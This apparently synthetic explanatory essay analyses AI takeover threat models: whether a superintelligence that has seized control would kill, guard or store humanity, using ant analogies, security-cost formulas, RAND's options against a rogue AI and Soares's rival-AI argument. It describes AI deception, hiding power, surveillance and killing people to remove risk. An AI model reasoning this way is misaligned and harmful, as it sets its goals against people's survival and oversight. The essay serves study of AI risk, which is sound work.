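# Whether a Vastly Superior AI Would Treat Human Resistance as Negligible

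## What is being asked, and three meanings of "negligible"

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, pursuing goals that nobody meant it to have, seizes control of the world from people. Most writing on the subject is about whether this could happen and how to prevent it. The narrower question here is whether anything people do against the AI could matter enough to affect how it treats them, if it has already taken over and they are still alive.

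A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. It need not be conscious or bear anyone ill will. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that only a conscious AI could be a threat, since developers train these systems towards complex strategic behaviour whether or not the systems are conscious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on the most powerful systems, gives the example of a chess program in its overview *The Problem*. The program plays relentlessly to win and works around obstacles without any human-like desire.

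Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans in every strategically relevant ability, including science, economics and war. MIRI's minimum example is a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which comes to roughly two centuries of thinking a week. The capability gap is how far the AI exceeds humanity as a whole, in ability and resources. An AI could outthink any single scientist and still be weaker than eight billion people with armies and factories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares the AI with everyone else combined. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, he counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

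A takeover happens when misaligned AI gains effectively all power over human affairs. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses nearly this definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, but he excludes cases in which the AI gets its power by paying people for it and largely honours the deal. Holden Karnofsky's blunter test, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, is that humanity has lost when the AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. A takeover is lopsided if the AI wins by such a wide margin that the outcome was never in doubt.

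One of two competing views is that a large enough capability gap makes people about as harmless to the AI as ants are to us, so guarding them takes almost none of its resources and gives it no reason to kill them. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) is a recent statement of this view, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has roughly estimated the resources required.

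On the other view, free people always pose some risk, mainly because they have built one superintelligence and might build another. A second powerful AI with different goals, or a rival AI, could threaten the first even if unaided people could not. An AI with a lot to lose would therefore use resources to remove the risk, as Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023).

### Why the question starts after the takeover

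Resistance matters while a takeover is still under way. People run the power stations and data centres, and an AI that has not yet won may kill them to improve its chances. *Superintelligence 8* describes Bostrom's outline of a takeover, in which the AI prepares in secret and then acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. It remains unclear whether an AI that has already won, and could safely stop killing people, would still see a reason to continue.

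Greenblatt sorts the deaths that an AI takeover might cause into three groups. Some people die because killing them helps the AI win or keep power. Others die because the AI's industry makes the planet uninhabitable and the AI is not motivated enough to prevent that. In a few scenarios, the AI wants to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing. He roughly estimates a 25% chance of human extinction given a takeover, with about 15 points from industrial expansion and about 4 from an active wish to kill. In cases where industry has not already caused extinction, he gives killing for power a 5% chance of doing so, but expects it to kill around a quarter of all people on average.

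Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so his numbers deserve limited weight. Still, they show how narrow the question is, since it concerns killing to keep power, which is just part of his smaller category. Even if human resistance could never trouble a superintelligence, most of the extinction risk in his estimate would remain. MIRI, which is much more pessimistic, makes the same distinction. It lists competition for control and the spread of infrastructure as separate dangers, and warns that an AI too powerful to regard people as a threat could still make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat.

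### Three options, and the cost of only one of them

Broadly, the AI can leave the remaining people living and free under guard, kill them, or keep only inert records of them, such as stored brain scans that are not running and cannot act. Bostrom described something close to the last option in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. He wrote that if human brains held information relevant to the AI's goals, the AI could take them apart, scan them and move the data into more efficient and secure storage.

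Living people require continuing security because they can act, for example by building a computer in a cellar. Dead people can't do this, and neither can people stored as files. Killing everyone would take effort, and a botched attempt could provoke a desperate response. Scanning eight billion brains would take work too. But either would be a one-time effort, whereas the AI would have to guard free people for as long as they and their descendants remained free.

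The boundaries between the options are somewhat blurry. A brain scan running on a computer may amount to a person who thinks, talks and plots, so this section counts such digital people as living people, even if whoever controls the hardware would find them easier to watch. Freedom also comes in degrees. People in a sealed habitat with no computers are still living people under guard, but they have less room to cause trouble.

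Records of people may preserve much of what an AI could want from the people themselves. One participant in the discussion under Greenblatt's post points out that an AI with stored humans could revive them later or trade them to another civilisation that values them. If so, an AI could see some use in humanity and still have no use for free humans, unless living people offered it something their records do not.

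Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive might delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Even preserving the Earth's environment, which would take more, would probably use less than a billionth of the resources the AI will eventually reach, and keeping people only as digital minds perhaps a trillionth. These estimates don't cover the resources the AI would need to guard people, or the risks it would face from what they might do.

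### The security cost

That second quantity is the security cost. It has two parts, what the AI spends on guarding against people and the loss it still expects from them despite the guarding:

S = C + p × L

The same sum applies to a jeweller who spends £1,500 a year on shutters and an alarm (C). Even with these precautions, there is a 1 in 400 chance each year (p) that burglars get in and empty the shop, which holds £200,000 of stock (L). Her expected loss, p × L, is £500 a year, so her security cost S is £2,000, even in a year when nobody tries to break in.

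She could lower p by raising C. A night watchman at £20,000 a year might make burglary all but impossible, but he could save her at most £500, so she does without him. A careful owner accepts some risk because removing the last of it costs more than it saves. She could also close the shop and pay nothing for security, but whether she should depends on what the shop earns.

C covers whatever the AI devotes to watching people, restricting their tools and protecting its own machinery from them. The remaining risk, p, is the chance that people seriously harm the AI's position anyway. Both p and C must cover the whole time that people stay free. For p, this matters because small yearly risks add up. A one-in-a-million chance each year, independent of other years, comes to about 63% over a million years.

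L is what the AI would lose. It might lose one power station to sabotage, or everything to a rival AI. Each kind of harm has its own probability and its own loss, and p × L stands for the sum of those products. If successful resistance would make the AI lose everything, its expected loss as a share of its resources is p, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of successful resistance means losing, on average, a thousandth of its resources.

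That last step assumes linear goals, for which doubling the AI's resources always doubles their value to it. An AI that was content with a modest amount might not much mind losing most of its resources, so its L would be smaller.

### Three claims in one word

When someone calls human resistance negligible, they may mean that it is very unlikely to succeed, so p is tiny. They may mean that it would take very little from the AI, so S is small relative to the AI's total resources. Or they may mean that it would take too little to change what the AI does. Whether this third claim is true depends on how much better or worse the AI's other options are, which the formula does not include.

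An example shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose the AI has a billion units of resources and uses 2 of them to guard people. People still have a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding, in which case the AI loses everything. This adds an expected loss of 1 unit, so S is 3. Resistance is almost certain to fail, and S is three billionths of the AI's resources. Now suppose that, after subtracting their upkeep, the AI gets 1 unit more from living, free people than from killing them and storing their records. (This figure includes whatever it saves by not killing and scanning them.) Leaving them free gains the AI 1 unit and loses it 3, so an AI that simply compares the two amounts kills them.

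If free people were worth 10 units to it, the same AI would leave them alone. Nothing about the resistance would have changed.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates why having vast resources doesn't imply a willingness to give up a tiny share of them. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a hole for the Earth. The same fraction of luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault can afford to give away $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who asks, and his wealth is no reason to expect him to. As Yudkowsky says, it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Yudkowsky is writing about sunlight, not guards, but the same reasoning applies. A loss far too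 small for its owner to notice can still decide the matter if there is no consideration on the other side.

There are other cases in which some of these claims are true and others are false. A one-in-a-thousand chance sounds negligible in daily life, but if the AI stands to lose everything, its expected loss is a million times the billionth that Greenblatt allows for preserving the Earth. A risk can also be neither remote nor harmless and still not change a decision. People keep dogs despite a real chance of being bitten, because they want the dogs.

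Much of the argument between the two views depends on which claim is at issue. The comparison with ants is most directly relevant to the odds, and the size of the AI's resources is relevant to the share. Soares's conclusion is about the decision, and he can keep it while conceding a good deal about the odds and the share.

### Whether the AI cares about people

None of this settles whether the AI cares about people. It might care about them and still fear them, or be indifferent to them and have nothing to fear. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount, and they treat this point as central in *Resources for Chapter 5*, the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt is less sure, and in a later comment he estimated a roughly 35% chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to spend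 more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it.

The AI's decision depends on both answers. The more it cares about people, the more it values leaving them free, and it has to weigh that value against the resources needed to guard them. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive to spare people could be enough to save them from the AI's industry, because sparing them would take so few resources, but that it would probably not do much to reduce killing for the sake of power. If guarding people also takes almost no resources, that second judgement looks too pessimistic for an AI that has already won, and a faint preference could protect people from both dangers.

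Even an AI that doesn't care about people could have a reason not to ruin them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than humanity and chooses between trading with people and robbing them. Even when people cannot escape, a patient enough AI takes some of what they produce and leaves the rest, because ruining them would cut its own future income. People in the model also have leverage (something they can withhold or a loss they can impose), because they can make robbery unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough to live on. All of this requires that people make something the AI cannot get more efficiently without them. MIRI expects that condition to fail, as it failed for horses once cars could do their work.

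## The comparison between humans and ants

Writers on AI have compared humans to ants for at least a decade. In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking asked readers to imagine that they were in charge of a hydroelectric project. They would have nothing against ants, but if there were an anthill in the valley they had to flood, the ants would drown. Elon Musk made the same point about building a road in a 2018 documentary, quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses the example of construction workers, who routinely kill ants without hating them. MIRI uses crabgrass on a building site instead of ants.

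These are all warnings about side effects. A road crew kills ants because they live where the road is going, and neither their number nor their behavior affects its decision. The anthill under the road therefore illustrates the largest category in Greenblatt's estimate, deaths from the AI's industrial expansion. The comparison relies on ants being unable to stop a bulldozer, but it gives no reason to believe that people couldn't stop the AI's expansion.

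### The ant on the pavement

The comparison with ants can also be reassuring. In a 2016 TED talk transcribed by DigitalCast, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris said that people annihilate ants when they want to put up a building, but otherwise don't go out of their way to harm them and even step over them on the pavement. World of Weird Things' *When machines won't need us anymore* (2025) describes a hypothetical superintelligence that finds people a mild annoyance at worst and goes off to work on its own projects. A participant in the forum discussion *Help me to understand AI alignment* says that people have never killed all the ants, or even tried to.

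This version does bear on resistance, because it explains the ants' survival by their harmlessness. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Ants cannot understand what people value, plan against it, or reach most of it.
2. People therefore lose almost nothing by leaving most ants alone, and they do leave most of them alone.
3. If the capability gap is large enough, people cannot understand what the AI values, plan against it, or reach it.
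4. The AI would therefore lose almost nothing by leaving people alone, and it would do so.

The essay site Wait But Why offers some support for the third step. It describes a machine so much more intelligent than us that it could spend years trying to teach us the simplest part of what it knows and still fail. We may well be unable to understand such a machine's science, but damaging something takes much less understanding than designing it. For example, someone who could never understand the physics of a reactor can still cut the cable that runs out of it.

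The last step also depends on killing people being more trouble to the AI than putting up with them. People leave ants alone partly because ants do little harm, and partly because killing them all would take an enormous amount of work. Plenty of householders who ignore the ants in the garden would get rid of them for good if they could do it by pressing a button. MIRI expects killing people to be less trouble for the AI than putting up with them, and thinks an AI with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals permanently would probably use it.

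### What ants cost people

The claims about ants, at least, can be tested, and the first is only partly true. Ants don't know what electrical cables are for, but some species chew through them and occasionally start fires. Farmers have abandoned entire plantations because of the little fire ant, which has a painful sting and tends insects that suck sap from crops.

These examples come from *Economic costs of invasive alien ants worldwide* (2022), which compiles 1,342 reported costs of ants living outside their native ranges. The reports go back to 1930, cover 12 species in 27 countries, and add up to $51.93 billion in 2017 dollars. Only $10.95 billion of this is money people have actually lost or spent. The rest is predicted, such as the losses expected if a species reaches a new area. The total also omits unreported costs, and the average species had no reported costs in 78% of the countries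 it had invaded. About 92% of the total is damage. Managing the ants once they had arrived accounts for $1.79 billion, and keeping them out for $236 million.

These sums are small compared with the human economy. The same paper cites a 2005 estimate that the red imported fire ant costs the United States about $1 billion a year, which was less than 0.01% of American output that year.

Ants can cause losses that are small but still large enough for people to act on. In the 1950s, the United States began a campaign to eradicate the fire ant that lasted 16 years and treated more than 56 million hectares, roughly the area of mainland France. The campaign failed. Fire ants have never threatened human control of North America, but people still went to great lengths to get rid of them.

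Later campaigns have done better, mostly on a much smaller scale. *Improving invasive ant eradication as a conservation tool* (Hoffmann, Luque and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 316 attempts to eradicate a distinct population of ants. It counted an attempt as successful if two years of monitoring found no survivors. Of the 218 with a known outcome, 144 (66%) succeeded, compared with 86% of attempts to eradicate mammals from islands.

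Of the 137 successful campaigns with a recorded area, 122 covered less than 10 hectares, about 14 football pitches. Together, the successful campaigns cleared around 9,500 hectares, a little less than the city of Paris. One campaign against fire ants at the port of Brisbane, in Australia, accounts for 8,300 of those hectares, and ants from a larger infestation about 20 kilometres away have since moved back into part of that area. Other large campaigns that began in Australia and China in the 2000s were still struggling when the review appeared.

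The statistics are less clear than this suggests about whether large infestations are harder to eradicate. When Hoffmann and colleagues modelled 152 first attempts, the choice of poison, the number of treatments and the method of spreading the bait significantly predicted success, but the area treated did not. Since most of these campaigns were small, the model provides little evidence about very large ones. The review's count also leaves out early campaigns that used organochlorine sprays, which many governments have since banned.

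Ants survive eradication campaigns because they are numerous and breed quickly, not because they outwit anyone. Howse, Haywood and Lester (2023), in *Sociality reduces the probability of eradication success of arthropod pests*, analysed 227 attempts to eradicate insects and similar animals. With other factors held constant, the odds of success were 79% lower for social species, mostly ants, wasps, bees and termites. The raw difference was smaller, with 33% of attempts against social species failing, compared with 24% of the others. A colony can lose many workers without producing fewer young. In one experiment they describe, paper wasp nests that lost up to 75% of their wasps grew almost as well as undisturbed nests.

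Humans' vast advantage in intelligence has therefore not made controlling ants easy, or even reliably possible. But it is doubtful how much of this applies to people. Hoffmann and colleagues list three conditions for a successful eradication: the method must reach every individual, it must kill them faster than they can breed, and no new ones may arrive from outside. All three are difficult to meet with ants. People are large and easy to find, and they take decades to replace their dead. After a worldwide takeover, there would also be nobody outside to move back in. By these standards, humanity would be an easier target than the fire ant, and if people are dangerous to the AI, it must be for reasons that don't apply to ants.

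### Crude tools and scarce attention

People who find the ant comparison reassuring have a good reply to these figures. Controlling ants is expensive because human tools are crude and human attention is scarce, and a superintelligence might not have either limitation.

The details of the campaigns support this. Eradicating the little fire ant from 27 hectares of Marchena Island, in the Galápagos, cost $16,380 per hectare. The money went mainly on people's time, with salaries, logistics and monitoring making up 75% of the total and bait and poison about 5%. Howse and colleagues also looked at 66 failed attempts with stated reasons. In 37 of them, the treatment didn't work well enough, and in a third of them, political or public support had faded. Running out of money was a fairly rare reason.

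Ignorance also limits human efforts to eradicate ants. One treatment with the poison hydramethylnon seems to eradicate even large populations of the African big-headed ant, but fire ants and Argentine ants need many treatments, and nothing obvious in the biology of the three species explains the difference. An AI might understand ants well enough to choose the right poison every time, and it could use machines to watch every nest for years, so the work wouldn't depend on people staying interested.

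Human methods are also getting better. In Howse and colleagues' model, the odds of success rise by nearly 5% for each year later that an attempt begins, which would double them about every 15 years. The Conversation's *How we wiped out the invasive African big-headed ant* describes one success, on Lord Howe Island in the Tasman Sea, where the ant had probably lived for at least a decade before anyone found it.

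The reply is convincing about guarding. It is easy to imagine a technology gap so large that watching people takes almost no effort, and the ant figures are not evidence against it. But better tools also make killing easier. Hoffmann and colleagues found only five successful eradications before 2000, covering 7 hectares in total. As baits improved, people eradicated more colonies over larger areas, rather than leaving the ants alone because they had become easier to control.

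That record covers only ants that people already considered pests, and nobody runs campaigns against harmless ants in a forest. Whether the AI would treat people like fire ants or like forest ants depends on what people could do to it.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Ants also come up in arguments about whether an AI would trade with people. Optimists suggest that it might do so instead of killing us, and the usual reply is that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, the researcher Katja Grace (2023) disputes the assumption behind this reply, which is that ants have nothing to offer or that people could simply take whatever they have. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks behind walls and keeping other insects off crops. Grace guesses that a colony of a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean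 for $5 a day. People can't get this work by force, since all they can do is kill the ants and take their crumbs.

She argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell an ant what to do or promise it something in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep its side of a bargain. An AI could talk to people, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. People wouldn't have to understand the AI's most advanced ideas, since even a message as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would be very useful.

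Grace is writing about trade, but that message matters for resistance too. Pest control takes effort partly because we can't warn the pests. If ants could understand a threat, many households would never need poison. An AI could tell people which places were off limits and what would happen to anyone who went there, and most would probably comply. In this respect people should be easier to control than ants. They would also be harder to trust, because they can make false promises.

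Grace accepts that people might eventually have less to offer an AI than talking ants could offer us. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in response to her, Soares argues that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. A participant in *Help me to understand AI alignment* doubts that communication would help much, arguing that if a colony of ants arranged themselves into an English sentence asking for mercy, people would talk about it for a few weeks and then carry on as before. That seems plausible for a plea, but a credible threat from the ants would get much more attention.

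### Where people differ from ants

An ant in Hawking's valley has no concept of a dam or of the engineers who built it. People under an AI would normally know that something ruled them, and could work out some of what it depended on, such as electricity and computer chips. If the capability gap were larger, the AI might deceive them well enough to remove much of this knowledge, by hiding its power or misleading them about where its machines were. But it couldn't make them as oblivious as ants, because people understand the idea of a hidden ruler and can suspect one without proof.

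People can also coordinate in ways that ants can't. The members of a colony work together extremely well, but separate colonies don't plan together against people. People can make plans with strangers on another continent and keep them secret for years. This ability is more vulnerable to a growing gap between AI and people, because it depends on private communication. An AI that could read every message and place a convincing informer in every group would leave people with very little ability to plan in secret.

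People already have weapons and laboratories, while ants have nothing comparable to a nuclear missile or a stock of dangerous viruses. An AI that had taken over would presumably have seized most of these weapons and laboratories, and a more capable one would be better at finding the rest and at building machinery that could survive an attack. It couldn't as easily confiscate the knowledge of how to make the weapons again.

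The participant who pointed out that people haven't killed all the ants thinks it matters more than any of these differences that ants didn't design our brains. If they had, they might have made us find ants as lovable as puppies. This affects whether the AI would care about people, not what people could do to it. The hope it offers is also limited. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants* that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions.

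Unlike ants, which can't produce anything cleverer than a human, people might build a rival AI, and this difference matters for resistance. A larger capability gap doesn't remove this ability, because it depends on people's own knowledge and equipment, which don't shrink as the existing AI improves. A more capable AI could make such a project less likely to succeed by confiscating chips and watching for hidden computers. But these are precautions that a person stepping over an ant doesn't need, and they count as part of the effort the AI puts into security.

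## What people could still do to a far more capable AI

People living under an AI that had taken over could attack its machinery or try to build a second superintelligence. An attack would destroy only what the attackers could reach, so the damage would be roughly the same however much the AI owned elsewhere. A rival AI might take a share of everything, so the potential loss would grow with the first AI's holdings.

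### Fixed and proportional losses

If the AI has a thousand power stations and people are certain to wreck ten of them, it will lose 1% of its power. If it later has a million and people can still wreck only ten, it will lose 0.001%.

Suppose that people also have a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a rival that takes half of whatever the AI has. On average, the AI loses 0.005% of its power stations this way, which is 0.05 stations when it has a thousand and 50 when it has a million. The average loss to the rival is therefore 1/200 of the loss to sabotage when the AI has a thousand stations, and five times the loss to sabotage when it has a million.

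In symbols, let W be the AI's total resources. Sabotage succeeds with probability p₁ and destroys an amount D, while a rival succeeds with probability p₂ and takes a fraction f of the total. The AI's expected loss, as a share of W, is

p₁ × D/W + p₂ × f

As W grows, the sabotage term shrinks towards zero. The rival term stays the same, unless growth also makes a rival less likely to succeed or reduces the share it could take. Growth therefore makes the AI safe from sabotage, at least as a share of what it owns, but it may not make the AI safe from a rival. (An AI with linear goals would still value each power station as much as it ever did, so it might act to save ten of them if it had no reason to keep people free.)

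Sabotage is also easier to recover from. An AI that doubles its machinery every month and loses 1% of it can replace the loss in about ten hours. A rival AI, however, can grow too. If both double their machinery every month, a rival with a thousandth of the total today will still have a thousandth in ten years.

The threat to an AI depends on whether the harm can spread to everything it has. An AI that still ran in a handful of data centres might lose everything to one well-aimed attack. But if it had already spread to other stars, a rival AI stuck on Earth might never take more than the Earth, unless the rival could corrupt the first AI's software from a distance.

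### Attacks on the AI's machinery

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines three ways of fighting a rogue AI that has spread around the world. It considers only options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach.

People could set off nuclear explosions far above the ground, creating a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics below. Vermeer finds the effect on the AI highly uncertain, because some equipment is much better shielded than the rest. The attack would also wreck infrastructure that people depend on, and might start a nuclear war.

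People could also try to shut down the internet to make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. A complete shutdown is unlikely to work because the internet has many alternative routes across many countries, and even a partial one would severely disrupt essential services.

The last option is to release specialised AI programs, either to find and delete the rogue AI or to use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative and warns that people might lose control of them too.

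He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. His analysis is preliminary and leaves out local measures, which he thinks might do better if countries prepared them together in advance. But his scenario is much more favorable to people than the one considered here, because it includes a working American government that still commands its nuclear weapons, and a takeover would presumably put an end to that.

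All three options also depend on the AI needing things that people built, and at first it might need a great many of them. The research group AI Impacts points out that AI runs on electricity from a grid that people operate, and that the grid has many parts that break and need replacing. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with just a few key companies at each step. Engineers hold much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

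While the AI still depended on people to make its chips, they could do it serious harm without weapons by refusing to work. If it killed the engineers too early, it would cut off its own supply of chips. But the AI would be trying to replace these people with its own machines, and once it had, each of Vermeer's options would be much weaker.

An electromagnetic pulse would do little to an AI whose hardware was well shielded or no longer on Earth, so most of the damage would fall on people. Shutting down the internet wouldn't isolate an AI with its own communication links. Programs that hunt the AI are harder to dismiss, since a flaw in its software might exist wherever its computers were. But people would have to find a way into computers they hadn't designed and might not understand. A program that could do this, and then defeat a superintelligence on its own machines, would have to be so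 capable that it would effectively be a rival AI.

### The argument from a rival AI

Soares makes the best-known case that people would remain dangerous in *But why would the AI kill us?* His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have just built one superintelligence.
2. If nobody stops them, they could build another.
3. People alone might stand no chance against the first AI, but their next superintelligence could be a real problem for it.
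4. The AI could deal with this by making all its infrastructure robust against whatever people build next, or by watching everyone closely enough to catch every attempt, even as people try to evade the watching.
5. Killing people looks easier than either.
6. An AI that doesn't care about people would therefore kill them.

Soares offers this as an additional reason. He thinks an indifferent AI would kill people for their resources anyway, so he could drop this argument without changing his overall conclusion.

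MIRI gives a shorter version of this argument under the heading "competition for control". It calls humans a potential threat and competitor to any superintelligence, if only because they could build another one, so it expects an AI to take any easy way of eliminating its rivals. Unlike Soares, MIRI doesn't claim here that guarding people would be difficult. If killing people were easy enough, an AI with no reason to want them around could find even a small risk worth removing.

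Both versions avoid the most obvious objection, that people are far too weak to threaten a superintelligence. People only have to be capable enough to start a new AI, which they have done before. The capability gap that then matters is between the first AI and the new one. Similarly, if a toddler with matches sets a house on fire, the outcome depends on how the fire compares with the fire brigade, not on the toddler's strength. A large capability gap between people and the first AI therefore can't settle the matter alone.

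### What a second superintelligence would take

People would not have to build a rival AI if one already existed at the time of the takeover. To build a new one, they would need chips, electricity, expertise and time, and they would have to keep the project secret throughout.

By 2025, companies were training their leading models on clusters of around 100,000 advanced chips. These clusters fill enormous buildings whose locations are mostly public knowledge. An AI that had taken over the world would surely control them, partly because it would have its own uses for them. People might keep gaming computers, phones and a few forgotten servers, but these are much less powerful and are scattered across the world. To train a large model on them, people would have to connect them over networks that the AI could monitor.

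People would also struggle to replace their chips, because they couldn't secretly rebuild an industry that depends on specialised companies all over the world. The supply chain that AI Impacts describes is an early weakness for the AI, but it would be a permanent one for people. If chips in heavy use last five to seven years, most of the chips people had at the takeover would wear out within a decade or so, although any in storage might last longer.

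Electricity would be almost as difficult. An advanced chip and its share of the server use a little over a kilowatt, about as much as an average American home. A cluster of 100,000 chips therefore needs as much power as a fair-sized city and turns nearly all of it into heat. Such a cluster would be very hard to hide from an AI that controlled the grid or had satellites.

Expertise is harder to take away. Thousands of people know how to train large models, and many of the methods are in published papers that anyone can store on a memory stick. People would also know that superintelligence was possible, and perhaps roughly how the first one had worked, which would save them from many dead ends. This knowledge would fade as researchers grew old, though, because their students would learn little about training large models without large computers to practise on. The know-how for making chips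 would probably disappear sooner, since much of it depends on apprenticeship.

A secret project with more people might finish sooner, but each additional person might reveal it. A smaller, slower project has to stay hidden for longer, perhaps for decades, from an AI that is getting better at searching.

The need for all five makes success much less likely. If people had a 10% chance of obtaining each of them, and the chances were independent, they would get all five about once in 100,000 attempts. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, because an AI careless enough to overlook a warehouse of chips might also overlook the warehouse's electricity use. People could also make a thousand separate attempts, which would give them about a 1% chance of at least one success if each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance.

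### Falling costs and surviving hardware

These requirements are based on what companies need now, and a later project might need much less. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years and about one in seventeen. The AI could then no longer protect itself just by watching for huge buildings and city-sized power supplies, and would have to search people's homes too.

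Costs probably would not keep falling like this after a takeover. Companies make training more efficient by running many experiments on large clusters, which people would no longer have. Some improvements also help mainly in very large training runs, so a small hidden project would benefit less from them. People could still make progress with pen and paper, but probably much more slowly.

A stored model might be a better shortcut. Some companies publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can download them, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. An AI could destroy every copy it found online and still miss one on a disconnected drive. People who recovered that copy wouldn't have to start from nothing, and the model might help them design the next one. A stored model that was already close to superintelligence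 would be especially dangerous to the first AI.

Surviving hardware matters most soon after the takeover, when there would be plenty of working chips and people who knew how to use them. Better methods could become more dangerous later, as they reduced the number of chips a useful project needed. An AI that confiscated the chips early could greatly reduce both dangers, but it would still have to stop people from building or stealing new ones.

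### Confiscating the chips

Soares compares killing people with building robust infrastructure and with monitoring everyone, but he omits the option of monitoring the chips instead of the people. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter argues that the AI could easily take all the GPUs and leave their owners alive. The commenter expects very few scenarios in which the AI kills people only because they might build another AI.

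Another commenter suggests that the AI could destroy all human technology, since eight billion people without it wouldn't produce a superintelligence any time soon. But they note that most people depend on global supply chains to survive, so for them this might be no better than being killed. Taking only the advanced chips would be much gentler. In 1990, the world supported more than five billion people without any chips suitable for training a modern AI. Hospitals, farms and power grids have since come to rely on newer computers, so taking the chips carelessly could still kill many people.

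MIRI's own policy proposals suggest that controlling chips could work. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, with tight control over whatever is needed to build it. Governments would track the relevant hardware and allow advanced AI work only in a limited number of monitored places. MIRI thinks learning to build superintelligence safely could easily take several generations of researchers, so the controls might have to last that long. They would also have to be extremely reliable, because MIRI expects a single failure to kill everyone.

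If quarrelling human governments could manage this, an AI that ruled the world should find it easier, because it wouldn't have to negotiate a treaty or worry about a powerful country cheating. The main difference is that its controls would have to last as long as free people did, which could be far longer than a few generations. Soares could also reply that even simple controls might be more trouble than killing everyone once. But people's ability to build a rival doesn't show that guarding them would take more effort than killing them.

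### The first AI's head start

Even if people finished a second superintelligence, it would start far behind. If the first AI doubles its machinery every month, it will have about a thousand times its starting amount after ten months and about a billion times after thirty. If a rival started thirty months later with the same initial amount and grew at the same rate, its share would stay at about a billionth of the total. By this reckoning, the first AI's growth protects it from later rivals.

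The first AI would also have had longer to think. MIRI's example of a minimal superintelligence thinks ten thousand times as fast as a human, and at that speed a one-year head start amounts to ten thousand years of human thought. That wouldn't necessarily bring ten thousand years of technology, because, as MIRI notes, developing technology takes tests as well as thought. But the first AI would also have a year's head start on those tests.

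A commenter under Soares's post concludes from this kind of head start that people couldn't compete. The first AI would be far better than people at building new superintelligences, so it should worry more about whether its own successors will share its goals than about rivals built by people. In the commenter's view, a later AI built by people would matter only if progress started fast and then slowed, so that the first AI couldn't pull far ahead. Someone else replies that the AI could have both problems at once. It could, but some of its defences against faulty successors could also work against a rival built by people.

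The condition about slowing progress could plausibly be met. Physics limits how fast and efficiently a computer can work, and there may be limits to how well any mind can plan with the information it has. If the first AI got close to these limits, a newcomer might eventually do the same. The first AI's lead in ability would then shrink, even as its lead in resources grew.

With equal ability and a billionth of the resources, the newcomer would probably lose an open fight. Its best chance would be to take over the first AI's machines instead of building its own, for example by finding a flaw in software that all of them shared. However large it had become, the first AI could lose everything through one such flaw. But the newcomer would have to find something that the first AI had missed in years of checking its own software, and use it before the first AI noticed that it existed.

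## How a gap in ability changes the odds: evidence from games

Board games provide the best available evidence on how people do against machines that are much better than they are, because games have exact scores and strong programs have played people many thousands of times. Games also provide some evidence on whether a far stronger player can have a fatal flaw that everyone has missed for years. A late rival AI would need to find such a flaw.

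### The Elo formula

Chess players measure ability with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A club player might have a rating of 1,500, a grandmaster about 2,500 and the world's best players about 2,800. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. Equal players have a D of 0, so each expects half a point. For a player rated 400 points below the opponent, D is −400 and E is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A gap of 800 points gives an E of 1/101, about 1%, and a gap of 1,200 gives 1/1,001, about 0.1%. At 3,600 points, the weaker player expects about one point per billion games.

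The evidence from games partly supports both views of human resistance. The weaker side's chance of winning falls so fast as the gap in ability grows that a fairly large gap is enough to make a win extremely rare. But the chance never reaches zero, so an AI with everything at stake would always have some risk to consider.

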